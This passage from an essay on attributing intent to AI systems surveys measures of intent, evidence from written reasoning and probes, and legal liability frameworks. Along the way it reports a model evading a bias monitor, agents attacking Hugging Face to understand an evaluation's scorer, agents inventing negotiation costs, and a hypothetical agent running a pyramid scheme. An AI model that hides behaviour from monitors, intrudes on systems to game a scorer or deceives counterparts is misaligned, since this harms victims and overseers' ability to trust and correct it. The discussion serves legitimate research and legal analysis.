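The result was different with MASK, a set of test prompts that cast the model in roles such as a secret service agent hiding a security breach. When told it could stop roleplaying, the model nearly always went back to describing itself as Gemini. Gemini 2.5 Pro also often guessed that an AI safety researcher had written the MASK prompt. An experimenter who adds a sentence to a prompt may therefore be changing the model's beliefs, its goals or the game it thinks it is playing, whereas the behavioural definition requires changing only the outcome.

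### How far an agent pushes an outcome

A measure from a doctoral thesis gives a number where the behavioural definition gives a yes or no. Cano Córdoba (2025), in *Towards Responsible AI*, represents the environment as a Markov decision process, which lists the possible states, the actions available in each and the probability that an action leads from one state to another. For a given outcome, an investigator calculates the highest probability that any policy could achieve, the lowest, and the probability under the agent's own policy. Then:

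- Agency = P(highest) − P(lowest)
- Intention quotient = (P(agent) − P(lowest)) / (P(highest) − P(lowest))

Suppose the probability of a crash is 0.9 under the policy most likely to cause one, 0.1 under the policy least likely to cause one, and 0.7 under the agent's actual policy. The agency is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, and the intention quotient is (0.7 − 0.1) / 0.8 = 0.75. A quotient of 1 means that the agent does as much as it can to bring the outcome about, and 0 means that it does as much as it can to prevent it. When agency is low, the quotient is weaker evidence of intent, because the agent's choices have little effect on whether a crash happens.

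Cano Córdoba does not require a quotient of 1, because an agent can aim at something and still fall short. Its training may have ended too early, it may have other goals to balance, or the world may differ from the one it trained in. For a sequence of states, he averages the quotients, weighting each by the agency in that state. If the agent in the example then reaches a state with an agency of 0.1 and a quotient of 0, the combined quotient is (0.8 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0) / 0.9, or about 0.67. The later state lowers the quotient only slightly because the agent could make little difference by then.

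Cano Córdoba's method is for use after an accident. In his example, a self-driving car hits a pedestrian on a wet road where a parked truck blocks the view. If the quotient is middling or the agency is low, investigators look at variants of the events, with the truck elsewhere or the road dry, until they have enough evidence or reach a preset limit. The thresholds can depend on the standard of proof and be stricter for a criminal case than for a civil claim. The comparison can also leave out unreasonable policies, such as stopping when no other road user is near. Cano Córdoba claims only to measure evidence of intent. He does not model the agent's beliefs, and a random agent could score highly by chance.

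The measure does less well with side effects. In the earlier example where both owners read the passenger list before deciding, the fraudster bombs every plane and the assassin bombs only full ones. Their quotients are as follows.

| | Deaths, full plane | Deaths, empty plane | Payment, full plane | Payment, empty plane |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraudster | 1 | None (agency is 0) | 1 | 1 |
| Assassin | 1 | None (agency is 0) | 1 | 0 |

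Both men score 1 for the deaths. The fraudster's willingness to bomb an empty plane is the best sign that he wants something other than the deaths, but the calculation excludes it because nobody can die on an empty plane. The payment column shows that the assassin is not after the money. It does not rule out that the fraudster wants the deaths, since a man who wanted both the money and the deaths would also bomb every plane.

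On a full plane, the payment and the deaths have the same probability under every policy the owner could follow, so they must have the same agency and the same quotient. The same holds for any side effect that always accompanies the goal. To separate the payment from the deaths, the investigator needs a situation in which the owner could have one without the other, perhaps by blowing up the plane in its hangar. If he chose the hangar, his quotient there would fall to 0 for the deaths and stay at 1 for the payment. Cano Córdoba's automatic method for generating variants keeps the main sequence of events, including the harm at the end, so it would probably not produce this case, though an expert writing the variants by hand could.

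The fraudster scores 1 for the deaths, which might suit someone who thinks that near-certain side effects are intended. But an owner who bombs a full plane believing it is empty would also score 1, and he has neither direct nor indirect intent to kill. The measure also works poorly when an action is unlikely to succeed. Ashton's bomb has a 1.5% chance of exploding, so the agency is only 0.015 for both the payment and the deaths. Almost any threshold would make this evidence insufficient, even though the owner is plainly trying to collect the insurance. His aim would be clear in a variant with a better detonator.

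### Which effects the agent responds to

Compagno and Zennaro get closer to separating a goal from its side effects, because they intervene on each effect separately. Their "intentional intervention" joins two copies of a causal model. One copy describes what would happen if the agent did nothing, and the other what happens when it acts. An arrow runs from the goal variable in the first copy to the action in the second, so the action depends on the goal but the model contains no loop.

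Compagno and Zennaro simulated the smoker from their example. Smoking raises both pleasure and tar in the lungs, with some random variation in each, and the person smokes if pleasure would otherwise exceed a threshold. The published equations imply that about 60% of such people smoke. Setting the tar to zero did not change this proportion, but setting the pleasure to zero changed it sharply. The equations imply that nobody would smoke in that case.

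The plane example has the same forked structure. The method tests the payment and the deaths one at a time, so it does not give the deaths the payment's score.

The data still don't show what the smoker foresaw, because a smoker who had never heard of tar would produce exactly the same data. Compagno and Zennaro assume that their smoker knows about the tar.

### Scoring the action as a whole

*The structure of intentional action*, by Pandžić, Broersen and Aarts, draws on neuroscience to identify five features of intentional action. It measures them with information theory, the mathematics of how much one thing helps to predict another, and sets aside the question of which outcome the agent is pursuing.

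| Feature | What it measures | Value for an intentional action |
|---|---|---|
| Conflict | How uncertain the next action remains to someone who knows the surroundings | High |
| Control | How far the agent acts against cues that made its action less likely | High |
| Memory | How well past actions predict the next one | High |
| Endogeny | How much any single event adds to that prediction | Near zero |
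| Complexity | How much events predict together that none predicts alone | High |

Control, the least obvious of these, is measured by how much an agent resists distractions. Suppose a commuter normally keeps walking with probability 0.9, but with probability 0.45 when she sees a $20 bill on the pavement. If she sees the bill and keeps walking, she shows one bit of resistance, because the bill halved the probability that she would. The bits add up over all the distractions she ignores. The standard illustration of complexity is a circuit that gives a signal when exactly one of its two inputs is on. Neither input alone helps to predict the signal, but the two together determine it.

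No single feature is enough, since throwing a die also produces a lot of conflict. Pandžić and colleagues expect a system that plans with a model of its environment to score high on memory, endogeny and complexity, and a reflex to score low on all three. They acknowledge that the account has no empirical validation yet.

The assassin with the passenger list is a difficult case for these measures. He bombs every full plane and no others, so the list alone completely predicts what he will do. His conflict score is zero, and there is nothing left for a combination of events to explain. Judged on this decision alone, a deliberate murder looks like a reflex. A longer record that included his preparations might look different. But even a good score would apply only to the act of bombing. It could not show whether he intended the deaths or the payment, because the measures are largely neutral about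 the content of an agent's goals.

Chiappetta and Mahari (2026), in *Intentionality is a Design Decision*, also propose five dimensions, but theirs include foresight. Evaluators would score a system from 0 to 4 on purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time and coherence, and the average would determine how much oversight the system should have. Chiappetta and Mahari call this a proposal for measurement, not a validated benchmark.

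Indirect intent depends on foresight, but a system's average score doesn't show how much foresight it has. A system with 0 for foresight and 4 for everything else averages 3.2, and so does a system with 4 for foresight and 3 for everything else. Only the second could have foreseen its side effects. Chiappetta and Mahari also suggest that developers could limit how far ahead a system plans to reduce its foresight. That would lower its score, but it would not obviously make the system safer, because the system could still cause harm it didn't foresee.

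### An effect ignored and an effect never foreseen

Indirect intent requires foresight, which the guarantee test cannot detect. If an agent does not change its behaviour when a side effect is certain to happen anyway, it may have foreseen the effect and disregarded it, or it may never have foreseen it. For example, suppose three owners each bomb a full plane for an insurance payment worth 100, with shopping worth 1 as usual. One expects the deaths and values them at −20. Another expects them and does not care. The third would care, but thinks the plane is empty.

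| Change | Expects deaths, minds them | Expects deaths, indifferent | Thinks plane is empty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passengers will die anyway | Bombs | Bombs | Bombs |
| Nobody can die | Bombs | Bombs | Bombs |
| For a cost of 10, he can destroy the plane after everyone has left | Pays the 10 | Bombs | Bombs |
| He must pay a fine worth 150 if anyone dies | Goes shopping | Goes shopping | Bombs |

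Guaranteeing or preventing the deaths does not distinguish any of the owners from the others. Offering a safer method identifies the owner who minds the deaths, because he would rather have 90 than 80. It does not distinguish the indifferent owner, who has indirect intent on the broad view, from the ignorant owner, who does not. The fine distinguishes these two because it gives every owner a reason to act on what he expects.

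In practice, the fine could spoil the experiment. An owner who thinks his plane is empty may wonder why someone is threatening to fine him for killing people, and then check the cabin. The GPT-4 translation has the same problem, because the model may have learned about the harm from the sentence meant to test it. Engineers could instead train a system with a penalty for the harm long before the test, so that the penalty would give it no new information during the test. But that training would give the system an incentive to learn to predict the harm, so its behaviour would no longer show what the original system had foreseen.

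Smith and colleagues explain why behaviour often leaves this open. An observer who knows any two of an agent's beliefs, desires and actions can usually guess the third easily. A hungry dog obviously wants food, so its actions reveal where it thinks the food is. Nobody is sure what a language model's desires are, or whether it has any, so an observer has to infer both its beliefs and its desires from the same actions. The owner of the full plane presents a similar puzzle, because he would do the same thing whether he was indifferent and had true beliefs or was concerned and had false ones.

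A system may also cause an effect through habit, without predicting it. Smith and colleagues discuss a language model that summarised loan applications. Its training rewarded it for favouring certain nationalities and penalised it for mentioning nationality. It learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, and a monitoring program did not catch this. The model might have planned this concealment, or training might have given it a habit of writing harshly about some people. Smith and colleagues think the habit more likely, given how narrow the training was, but say that only further investigation could show which it was. A useful test would be to tell the model that nobody is monitoring the summaries. If it then mentioned nationality openly, that would suggest the wording had depended on its prediction of what the monitor would do.

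An alternative is to ask the system what it expects. Before the fraudster's program acts, an investigator could ask it for the probability that someone will die, or ask an identical copy to avoid disturbing the original. Consistent answers to differently worded questions would be reasonable evidence, although Smith and colleagues point out that interrogation may fail when a system is keeping up a lie. Using a copy also raises a legal problem, because its answer shows what the program could predict when asked, and the original may never have considered the question. The answer may be enough to show that the system should have foreseen the deaths, but not that it did foresee them.

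Researchers can try to plant a belief instead, by training a model on invented documents that treat some claim as true. They could then compare two otherwise identical recommendation algorithms, only one of which has acquired the belief that its suggestions distress people. Planting beliefs works only some of the time, and less well for implausible claims. Researchers also have to check whether the model has acquired the belief, using much the same questions and behavioural tests as before. If distress has no bearing on the algorithm's goals, the two versions will behave alike even when the planting has worked.

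Looking inside the system might work even if the agent doesn't care about the harm. A probe is a small classifier that reads a network's internal activity and might, for example, flag statements that the model treats as false. But someone has to train and check the probe on cases where the right answer is already known. Smith and colleagues argue that the field lacks such cases for strategic deception, because labelling them requires knowing the model's beliefs and aims. A probe for foreseen harm would presumably have the same problem.

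### What written reasoning reveals

Many language models write out their reasoning before they act, and this may be the best available evidence of their intent. In the banana game, GPT-4 wrote that it first had to get the user to say "monkey", and it then did what it had written. When a stated plan matches later behaviour, the two together are better evidence than either alone.

Smith and colleagues think that, for the models they discuss, a clear written statement of an intention to deceive usually settles whether the model intended to deceive. Models in late 2025 were much less capable when they could not write out their reasoning, and the most sophisticated deception researchers had found relied on written reasoning. Smith and colleagues note that the finding about deception is partly circular, because deception that leaves no written trace is harder to find.

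The absence of such a statement is much weaker evidence, because written reasoning does not always reflect how a model reached its answer. Smith and colleagues also expect written reasoning to become less informative if models learn to do more thinking without writing, to encode what they write, or to reason in a form other than language. The late-2025 finding may not hold for all of the considerably more capable models released since then. A model that treats its situation as fiction may also write down a character's reasoning.

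Written reasoning is likely to reveal means more reliably than side effects. An agent that has to work out how to reach a goal benefits from writing down the steps, but it need not mention a harm that does not affect the plan. A fraudster's program would probably write about the detonator and the insurance policy. It could leave out the passengers because it had not thought of them or because they made no difference to the plan, so the omission would not settle whether it indirectly intended their deaths. If it wrote "everyone on board will die" and then planted the bomb, that would be about the strongest evidence of foresight possible.

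### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, about 700 of some 1,200 OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, concluded in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (August 2026) that the agents' main motive seemed to be to understand how the evaluation's scorer worked, rather than to steal the answer keys.

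If that is right, the agents broke into the company's systems as a means to an end. An experimenter could check this by applying the guarantee test to copies of the agents in a sealed simulation. If the copies no longer attacked when given a full description of the scorer beforehand, they had intended the break-in as a way of getting that information. If giving them only the answer keys did not stop them, that would support METR's view that the keys were not what the agents were after. Violating the company's security would then count as directly intended, at least for agents that understood whose systems they were entering, even if none of them wished to harm Hugging Face.

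On this account, other harms of such an attack would be side effects, because they would not have helped the agents understand how the scorer worked. They could include the cost of investigating and repairing the damage, disruption for customers, and the exposure of data unrelated to the scorer. Whether the agents indirectly intended these harms depends on whether they foresaw them as near-certain, which can't be determined from a finding about motive. The repair costs are the most likely to qualify, because almost any successful break-in leads to some. An investigator would still need evidence that the agents had expected them, such as a forecast in their reasoning from before or during the attack.

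An agent might also have thought the company's systems were part of the exercise. Like the owner who thinks his plane is empty, it would then not have intended a real intrusion or the costs that followed. Some of the roughly 700 agents may have understood the situation while others did not, and some may have joined for reasons other than the main one METR identified. An investigator would therefore have to examine the agents individually before ascribing the same intent to all of them.

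## The view that responsibility does not need the AI's intent

Repairing Hugging Face's systems costs the same whatever the agents that broke in expected. If a court found that the agents' operator had been careless, it could make the operator pay without examining each of the roughly 700 agents. Ayres and Balkin (2024), in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions*, argue that courts should deal with harm from AI systems in general this way.

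Many rules, from defamation to criminal law, apply only to someone with a particular state of mind. Ayres and Balkin argue that today's AI systems do not have intentions in the way people do, so a company that replaced its staff with software might cause the same harm and escape liability. They compare the company to an employer, who is responsible for what his staff do on his behalf and for training or supervising them badly. A firm that hosts a program for the public would likewise have to make it reasonably safe. In each case the court would apply an objective standard, which depends on people's conduct and not on what they were thinking. The most familiar is negligence, the failure to take reasonable care, and another is strict liability, under which even a careful person has to pay.

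The best argument for this view is that the usual reason courts consider a defendant's mental state does not apply to programs. Considering it lets some harmful conduct go unpunished, and the usual reason for accepting this is to protect people's freedom. For example, an American politician who sues for defamation has to show that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored whether it was. Otherwise, people might keep quiet for fear of making an honest mistake. A program has no freedom to protect and will not keep quiet for fear of a lawsuit.

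Suppose someone asks a language model to list a neighbour's crimes, and it invents several, with dates. Ayres and Balkin treat the model as a badly designed product and ask whether its makers chose the training material carefully, tested the model and filtered its output. They see no sense in asking whether the model lied. The person who publishes the list does have a state of mind, so the ordinary rules apply to him.

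But the people who pay are human, and the fear of liability can discourage them. Ayres and Balkin partly meet this objection by asking only for reasonable precautions. In copyright cases, for example, a company that took these precautions would have a defence even if its model still copied some protected work. The objection has more force in criminal law. Where an offence requires a human offender to have acted with purpose, Ayres and Balkin would hold the people behind an AI system liable for failing to take reasonable care. If a court applied that to murder, it could convict a programmer for carelessness, while anyone else would have to have killed intentionally. Their two worked examples, defamation and copyright, are mainly about money.

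Despite their paper's title, Ayres and Balkin also want the law to presume that AI programs intend the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of their actions. This is close to the rule for people in *DPP v Smith*, which Parliament abolished in 1967. The presumption is less unfair to a program, because nobody will imprison it. It provides a way to start a claim against people, but it would assign the same intent to kill to the fraudster's program, the assassin's program and a program that believed the plane was empty, as long as the deaths were foreseeable.

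### A harm that only the developer could predict

Two proposals from 2026 set out in more detail how to trace responsibility for a machine's conduct to a person. *Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) gives an example that fits both. A user asks an AI agent called CreatorBot for a report on market trends. CreatorBot launches several other agents, which copy large amounts of copyrighted material. The user copied nothing himself and did not know about the copying, and the developer can say that its product has many lawful uses.

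Now suppose the developer's tests had shown CreatorBot copying protected databases in 3% of research tasks, and the developer released it without a filter or a warning. The developer, unlike the user, could have predicted the harm.

Hilbert (2026) would look for human decisions at five stages, which he calls layers in *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows*. In this case, the developer also sells the product.

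| Layer | Human decision | In this case |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | What the system should optimise | The developer rewards thorough reports |
| 1 | How to train it | The developer sees the 3% and does not correct it |
| 2 | How to deploy it, and with what safeguards | The developer sells it without a filter or a warning |
| 3 | What to ask it for | The user asks for a lawful report |
| 4 | What to do if it causes harm | Whoever learns of the copying has to act |

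At each layer, Hilbert asks whether the decision is attributable to that person, whether it caused a foreseeable kind of harm, and how much of the responsibility that person bears as a result. The developer would bear nearly all of it, and the user would bear some only if he found out about the copying and carried on.

Hilbert compares a language model to a die with an enormous number of sides. Its maker chooses how likely each result is, but not any particular roll. Hilbert suggests that a clear warning about a rare, dangerous run of rolls might shift responsibility to the user. That seems right only if the user can reduce the risk, such as by stopping CreatorBot from launching other agents. Ayres and Balkin say that a warning does not excuse careless design.

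Mukherjee and Chang first examine the machine, treating its pursuit of goals as a proxy for intent, its predictions as a proxy for foresight and its safety features as a proxy for care. They then divide the blame using a graph of the causal links between the people, firms and systems involved. An investigator would ask whether CreatorBot kept finding ways round paywalls, whether it could recognise a licence that forbade copying, and whether anything in its design would have stopped it. If it could read the licence but nothing made it comply, the developer had left out an obvious safeguard. Mukherjee and Chang call this a "permeable" legal fiction because a court looks through the machine's apparent agency to the people behind it, without making the machine a legal person.

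Both methods therefore assign responsibility to the developer, but they rely on different evidence. If the company had deleted its test results, an investigator could still study CreatorBot itself. When evidence is missing, Hilbert would presume that the product was defective unless the company proved otherwise. His method works better for systems that do not pursue goals in the ordinary sense. One of his examples is an algorithm that made it unfairly hard for Black patients to get extra care because its designers used past healthcare costs as a proxy for medical need. The fault lay in that choice, and studying the algorithm's "goals" would add little.

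Hilbert, who has given expert testimony in lawsuits over social media algorithms and AI, overstates the role of intention when he says that responsibility follows human intention. CreatorBot's developer intended to reward thorough reports, but that does not mean it intended the copying. The case against the developer is that it knew about the 3% and did nothing. When Hilbert grades people by what they "knew or should have known", he is using knowledge and negligence, much as Ayres and Balkin do.

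The proxies that Mukherjee and Chang use could mislead a court in another way, because a machine's forecast is not its developer's. CreatorBot might assign a 99% probability that a particular website forbids copying, even though nobody at the company has heard of the site. The company knows only the general rate, from which it can expect about 300 cases of copying in 10,000 tasks. That knowledge may be enough to hold the company responsible, but a court would need separate evidence of it.

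### When nobody had both knowledge and control

The philosopher Andreas Matthias introduced the term "responsibility gap" in 2004. According to Krook's (2026) summary in *The AI Criminal Mastermind*, we normally hold manufacturers responsible for their products' defects, but the manufacturer of a learning machine may be unable to foresee or control what it does. Society then has to either ban such machines or accept that nobody is responsible for some of the harm they do.

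Often the person who knows about a risk is not the one who controls it. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) describe how this happens in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, a study with funding from Microsoft. A developer knows many of its model's weaknesses but not what customers will use the model for, and the customers may never hear about those weaknesses, sometimes because the developer keeps them confidential. A bank that uses an AI agent may then have to answer to its regulator for risks that only the developer knew about. Reed and colleagues suggest that regulators could close this gap by placing duties on developers too.

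They could not close every gap this way. Reed and colleagues point out that some risks arise only when components from different companies interact, so perhaps no one could have passed on a warning.

Even when someone was at fault, it may be impossible to find that person. Hilbert argues that human intentions lie behind every output of every existing AI system, and that this would change only if a system could replace all its goals with ones that did not derive from people. That may be true of causes, but tracing the cause of a harm does not always tell the victim who was responsible, for example when an anonymous user left the agent running. Marginal Revolution's *Governing agentic AI* (2026) quotes the economist Shruti Rajagopalan, who says that there is sometimes no identifiable human in the responsible position. She does not think that making AI systems legal persons would solve this.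 Corporations, Hindu idols and rivers have all had legal personality, but it has worked through human officeholders whom a court could find, question and replace.

Victims can still receive compensation when nobody is to blame. Hilbert mentions the American vaccine injury fund, which gets its money from a tax on each dose. About 60% of its awards come from settlements in which the government makes no finding that the vaccine caused the injury. A similar fund for AI would pay victims without anyone having to prove fault, but victims would not learn from it who, if anyone, had wronged them. If no person could have foreseen or prevented the harm, having nobody to blame is no more a defect in the law than it is after a lightning strike, although it is harder to accept when a machine planned the harm step by step.

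### Crimes that an AI agent directs

Krook imagines a user who tells an AI agent to make him lots of money. The agent sets up an illegal pyramid scheme and hires people through online labour platforms to register the company and run the meetings. Neither the user nor the developer intended a crime, and the agent cannot legally have a guilty mind. The people it hired are liable only if they knew what they were involved in.

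In criminal law, when someone takes part in a crime unknowingly, responsibility passes to the person who planned it. In the old case of *Saunders and Archer*, a man gave his wife a poisoned apple, and she gave it to their child, who died. She was innocent because she did not know about the poison, and he was guilty of murder although he had not given the apple to the child himself. If an AI agent made the plan, this rule would pass responsibility to the AI, which cannot be prosecuted.

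Krook considers four parties (user, AI agent, developer and hired human) in each of five scenarios and reports that the party is not liable in nine of the 20 outcomes. Five of those nine are the AI agent, once in each scenario, so the count does not mean that nearly half of such crimes would go unpunished. His more informative result is that there is only one clear conviction, that of a user who sets out to commit a crime.

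Negligence fills only part of this gap. Proving that the developer of the pyramid scheme's agent was careless might get the investors their money back, but it would not prove fraud. If the developer tested the agent thoroughly and installed sensible safeguards, it took reasonable care, even though the agent got round them. Krook adds that common-law courts are reluctant to treat a failure to act as a crime. One exception concerned a passenger who could have stopped a driver from crashing, but a developer is not present when the user types his request. If several companies' agents took part, or the user is anonymous, it may be impossible to prove whether an agent disobeyed its instructions or followed them.

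There is also a danger that prosecutors will charge whoever was nearest to the harm. After an Uber self-driving test car killed someone in 2018, prosecutors found no basis for charging the company but charged the safety driver, who later pleaded guilty to endangerment. Charging her was not obviously unjust, because she had a duty to watch the road. But Mukherjee and Chang use the case to show how blame can fall on the closest human regardless of how much control that person had over the system. In a crime directed by an AI agent, the closest human might be someone the agent paid to buy a rucksack.

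To close the gap, Krook proposes strict liability for users and hired workers where the risk is common knowledge, and for developers where the harm is systemic or to the public. Gervais and Nay prefer to ask whether releasing the system was reckless. They also suggest endangerment offences, which would punish people for creating an unjustifiable risk even if no harm followed. Their approach seems fairer, because it convicts developers of what they did rather than of the machine's fraud or murder. But recklessness requires awareness of the risk, so a prosecutor would have to show what the developer knew about how the system behaves.

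### What a description of the system's aims is still good for

Gervais and Nay think experiments on AI agents can help show this. In 50 trials, they asked an agent to build a small web server despite problems such as missing software and corrupted settings. The agent usually changed its approach after a failure, but it never switched to a different goal. In another experiment, pairs of agents negotiated 100 software licences. The agents invented budget limits and costs that were not in their instructions. Gervais and Nay argue that a company that knows about such results cannot plausibly call it a freak accident when its own agent deceives a customer.

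The results are preliminary, partly because an AI coding tool ran the experiments and did the first evaluation with little human guidance. An agent's persistence in building a server also does not show that it would persist in a crime. Even so, if testing shows that an agent treats deception as a means to its goal, its developer has reason to expect more deception.

But what if the evidence was in the company's files and nobody read it? Perrier (2025), in *Operationalising Extended Cognition*, offers a score for how far a company can be taken to know a fact. For each way of finding the fact out, the score is:

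score = (1 − ε) / (1 + T/τ)

T is the expected search time, τ is a reference time that suits the context, and ε is the chance that the answer is wrong. The company's score is the score of its best available method, and the company counts as knowing the fact if that score reaches a chosen threshold.

Suppose that CreatorBot's test records mention the copying, τ is nine hours and ε is 0.05. If a search tool would find the entry in one hour, the score is 0.95/1.11, or about 0.86. If an employee would have to read files for 90 hours, it is 0.95/11, or about 0.09. With a threshold of 0.8, the company counts as knowing about the copying in the first case but not in the second. The score is suited to judging what a developer *should* have known. It cannot establish the actual foresight that indirect intent requires, because it measures access to a fact and not whether anyone thought about it. Used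 alone, it would also reward companies for keeping messy records. Perrier does, however, treat failure to check a system's reliability as a fault in itself.

A description of CreatorBot's aims would also help the developer stop the copying. Three versions of the agent might copy the same database for different reasons.

| Why it copied the database | Intent to copy protected material | If the developer blocks that website | Better remedy |
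|---|---|---|---|
| It needed the data for the report and knew they were protected | Direct | It looks for another protected source | Supply licensed data, or bar all protected sources |
| It saves every page it opens, and knew this one was protected | Indirect | It saves protected pages elsewhere | Make it skip pages that it knows are protected |
| It misread the licence and thought the data were free | None | It misreads similar licences elsewhere | Improve how it reads licences |

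The developer who knew about the 3% is responsible in all three cases, so a court would not need the table to award damages, though it might need the table to decide what to order the developer to do next. The table also helps predict what will happen as the agent becomes more capable. A more capable agent should misread fewer licences, but one that aims to obtain protected data may get better at finding it.

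Ayres and Balkin could accept all of this. They expect designers to test their systems and keep correcting them, and a designer who takes reasonable care will want to know what a system is pursuing. Their argument shows that a court can hold people liable without establishing the machine's intent, but it does not show that knowing that intent is useless.

Some proposals do need the AI's intent. In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025) want developers to design AI agents that obey human laws themselves. An agent that trades on a financial market would then have to avoid spoofing, and it would need some test of whether it intends to cancel its orders to check its own plans against that rule.

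### The machine's intent, people's liability and the machine's guilt

Whether an AI system intended a harm does not determine whether a person is liable for it. In October 2023, a self-driving Cruise car dragged a pedestrian who was trapped underneath it after a collision. According to Mukherjee and Chang, its sensors had detected and tracked the pedestrian, but its software misclassified what had happened and made the car pull over. The car was not trying to drag anyone and apparently did not predict that it would, so it had neither direct nor indirect intent under any of the definitions. Its maker could still be liable if a reasonable developer would have prepared for such an accident. Conversely, the agent in the pyramid scheme may meet every test for intending to deceive investors, but its user and developer might not be liable if the user asked for nothing illegal and the developer took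 every reasonable precaution.

Neither of these findings settles whether the system itself is morally responsible. Gervais and Nay say that punishment only makes sense for something we can blame and sanction in a morally meaningful way, and that AI systems do not qualify. Krook raises a practical difficulty. If a court punished one copy of an agent, the user could start another, and if it punished the whole model, it would also punish copies that had done nothing wrong.

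Krook's difficulty is a reason not to punish AI systems, but it does not prove that they are blameless. A person who dies before trial cannot be punished either, but may still have been guilty. To show that a system was guilty, someone would have to argue that it could understand why the harm was wrong and could have acted on that understanding. Passing the guarantee test would not be enough, because a simple program that plants bombs only when there is money to collect would pass it.

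## Where a means ends and a side effect begins

The fraudster says he intended to blow up the plane, not to kill anyone. Someone who blows up a person could try the same defence. Foot (1967), in *The Problem of Abortion and the Doctrine of the Double Effect*, describes cavers trapped by rising floodwater behind a fat man who is stuck in the mouth of the cave. He would survive the flood because his head is outside, but the cavers will drown unless they blast him out with a stick of dynamite. They could do so and then claim that they wanted "only to blow him into small pieces", and that his death was a side effect. Foot thinks this defence is ridiculous. She expects supporters of the doctrine of double effect to reject it too, but to have considerable difficulty saying where the line is.

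In Foot's other example, a woman in labour will die unless a surgeon crushes her child's skull. Catholic moralists condemned this as a directly intended killing but allowed a hysterectomy that would also kill a foetus. The legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart objected that the child's death does nothing to save the mother. The surgeon could truthfully say that he needed only a narrower skull. Foot replies that the crushing and the death are much too close to separate, and then asks what the criterion of closeness is.

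The closeness problem is the difficulty of saying when a harm is so bound up with an intended means that it must count as intended too. Delaney's *Two Cheers for "Closeness"* describes how what looks like an intended bad effect usually turns out to be an intended neutral effect, closely connected to a bad one that the agent only foresees. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Doctrine of Double Effect* reports that no clear solution has emerged.

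The philosopher Jonathan Bennett applied the same reasoning to the terror bomber. *Quinn on Double Effect* (Fischer, Ravizza and Copp, 1993) explains his argument that the bomber needs the civilians only to seem dead until the war ends. If they miraculously came back to life afterwards, the plan would still have worked. *Revising the Doctrine of Double Effect* (McMahan, 1994) gives a version without a miracle, in which the civilians hide in deep shelters until their government has surrendered.

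McMahan calls this the narrow conception of an intended means, because it includes only what the agent believes is minimally necessary for the end. But hardly any plan strictly requires a death. A contract killer who gets his fee when the newspapers report the death needs only the report. The fraudster could deny that he even intended to destroy the plane, since the insurer has to believe in the explosion only until it pays. Among the bombers, the assassin would still count as intending the deaths, because he wants them for their own sake. McMahan says that the doctrine of double effect then becomes "limitlessly permissive". Most people think that an army may sometimes bomb a military target even though civilians will die, but may not bomb civilians to frighten their government. Without a workable way to distinguish the two, they would have to reject nearly all modern war or accept terrorism.

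### One crime, two sets of variables

Causal models deal with part of this problem, because guaranteeing an outcome also guarantees its effects. If the contract killer's victim were certain to die anyway, the newspapers would report the death and the fee would arrive. He therefore intends the death as well as the report under the guarantee test. But this works only if the modeller treats the death as a single outcome that causes the report.

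Suppose the terror bomber has the same utilities as the fraudster. The enemy's surrender is worth 100 to him, the permanent loss of the civilians is worth −20, and staying on the ground is worth 1, so the raid is worth 80. One modeller uses a single variable for the civilians' deaths, and this variable causes the surrender. Another follows Bennett and uses two variables, one for the civilians being lifeless until the war ends and one for their being lifeless afterwards. Only the first causes the surrender. The plane case can also have two models. The original has separate variables for the explosion and the deaths, while the alternative combines them into one, "plane destroyed with everyone aboard".

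| Model | Outcome guaranteed | Value of doing something else | At least 80? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raid, one variable | Civilians dead | 81 | Yes |
| Raid, two variables | Lifeless until the war ends | 101 | Yes |
| Raid, two variables | Lifeless afterwards | −19 | No |
| Plane, separate variables | Deaths | −19 | No |
| Plane, combined variable | Plane destroyed with everyone aboard | 81 | Yes |

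With the combined variable, the fraudster intends an outcome that includes the deaths of everyone on the plane, although the facts and his utilities are the same as before. The value of 81 is also the same as what shopping was worth to him when the explosion was guaranteed and the deaths followed from it. The two models differ only in the name of the outcome that has this value.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner found the same thing in the loop version of the trolley case, where the trolley stops because it hits a man on the side track. If the model has separate variables for the collision and the death, the person at the lever intends the collision but not the death. If the model has only a variable for the death, and the death is what stops the trolley, the person intends the death. They conclude that intention depends on the choice of variables, as causation and blameworthiness do.

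A modeller could exploit this to make a side effect that is certain to occur count as intended, by combining it with a means. The agent would then get everything its action would have produced, and could go shopping as well. The fraudster, for example, would count as intending "plane destroyed and airport café short of customers". The modeller could also make a harm count as unintended by splitting off the part that the plan uses.

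Banning splitting would not be a good solution, because Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner needed an extra variable to get the right answer about the student who wants both good grades and a job. They note that this variable serves the same purpose as the separate variable for the death in the loop. Ward and colleagues' definition has the same weakness, because it also starts from a given set of variables. In Khaitovich and Özgün's logic, the modeller similarly chooses what the agent's problem contains.

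### Using the agent's own variables

One response is to divide events the way the agent does. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest this when they say that the model with no separate event for the collision suits someone who cannot even imagine the trolley hitting the man without killing him. This approach also fits with using a subjective model to represent the agent's beliefs about causes.

The approach works well when an agent does not know something. McMahan mentions a terror bomber who does not know that his cousins are among the civilians. He intends to bomb the civilians but not his cousins. Bennett's bomber is different because he knows exactly what will happen to the civilians and aims at only part of it.

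In the plane case, the fraudster puts separate values on the money and the deaths, so he evidently distinguishes the deaths from the explosion that pays him. In a model that uses his own variables, he does not intend to kill anyone. An owner who thought of blowing up a full plane only as a single event would intend both the explosion and the deaths.

This response rewards people for making fine distinctions. Suppose the second owner is driving to the airport when a friend asks whether he would mind if the passengers somehow survived. He says he would be glad, and plants the bomb as planned. Under this response, the friend's question has given him a new variable and so removed his intent to kill. Most adults can see the difference between an explosion and a death once someone mentions it, so the response would excuse nearly everyone whom Bennett's argument excuses.

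### Fixing the variables by a public standard

A court could instead refuse to let defendants choose their own descriptions. *What have I done?* supports this with an argument from Wittgenstein that intentions, like meanings, are essentially public. On this view, anything that could not be public is not part of what we mean by "intention". If so, the cavers cannot make the man's death unintended by privately describing the plan as an attempt to clear the exit.

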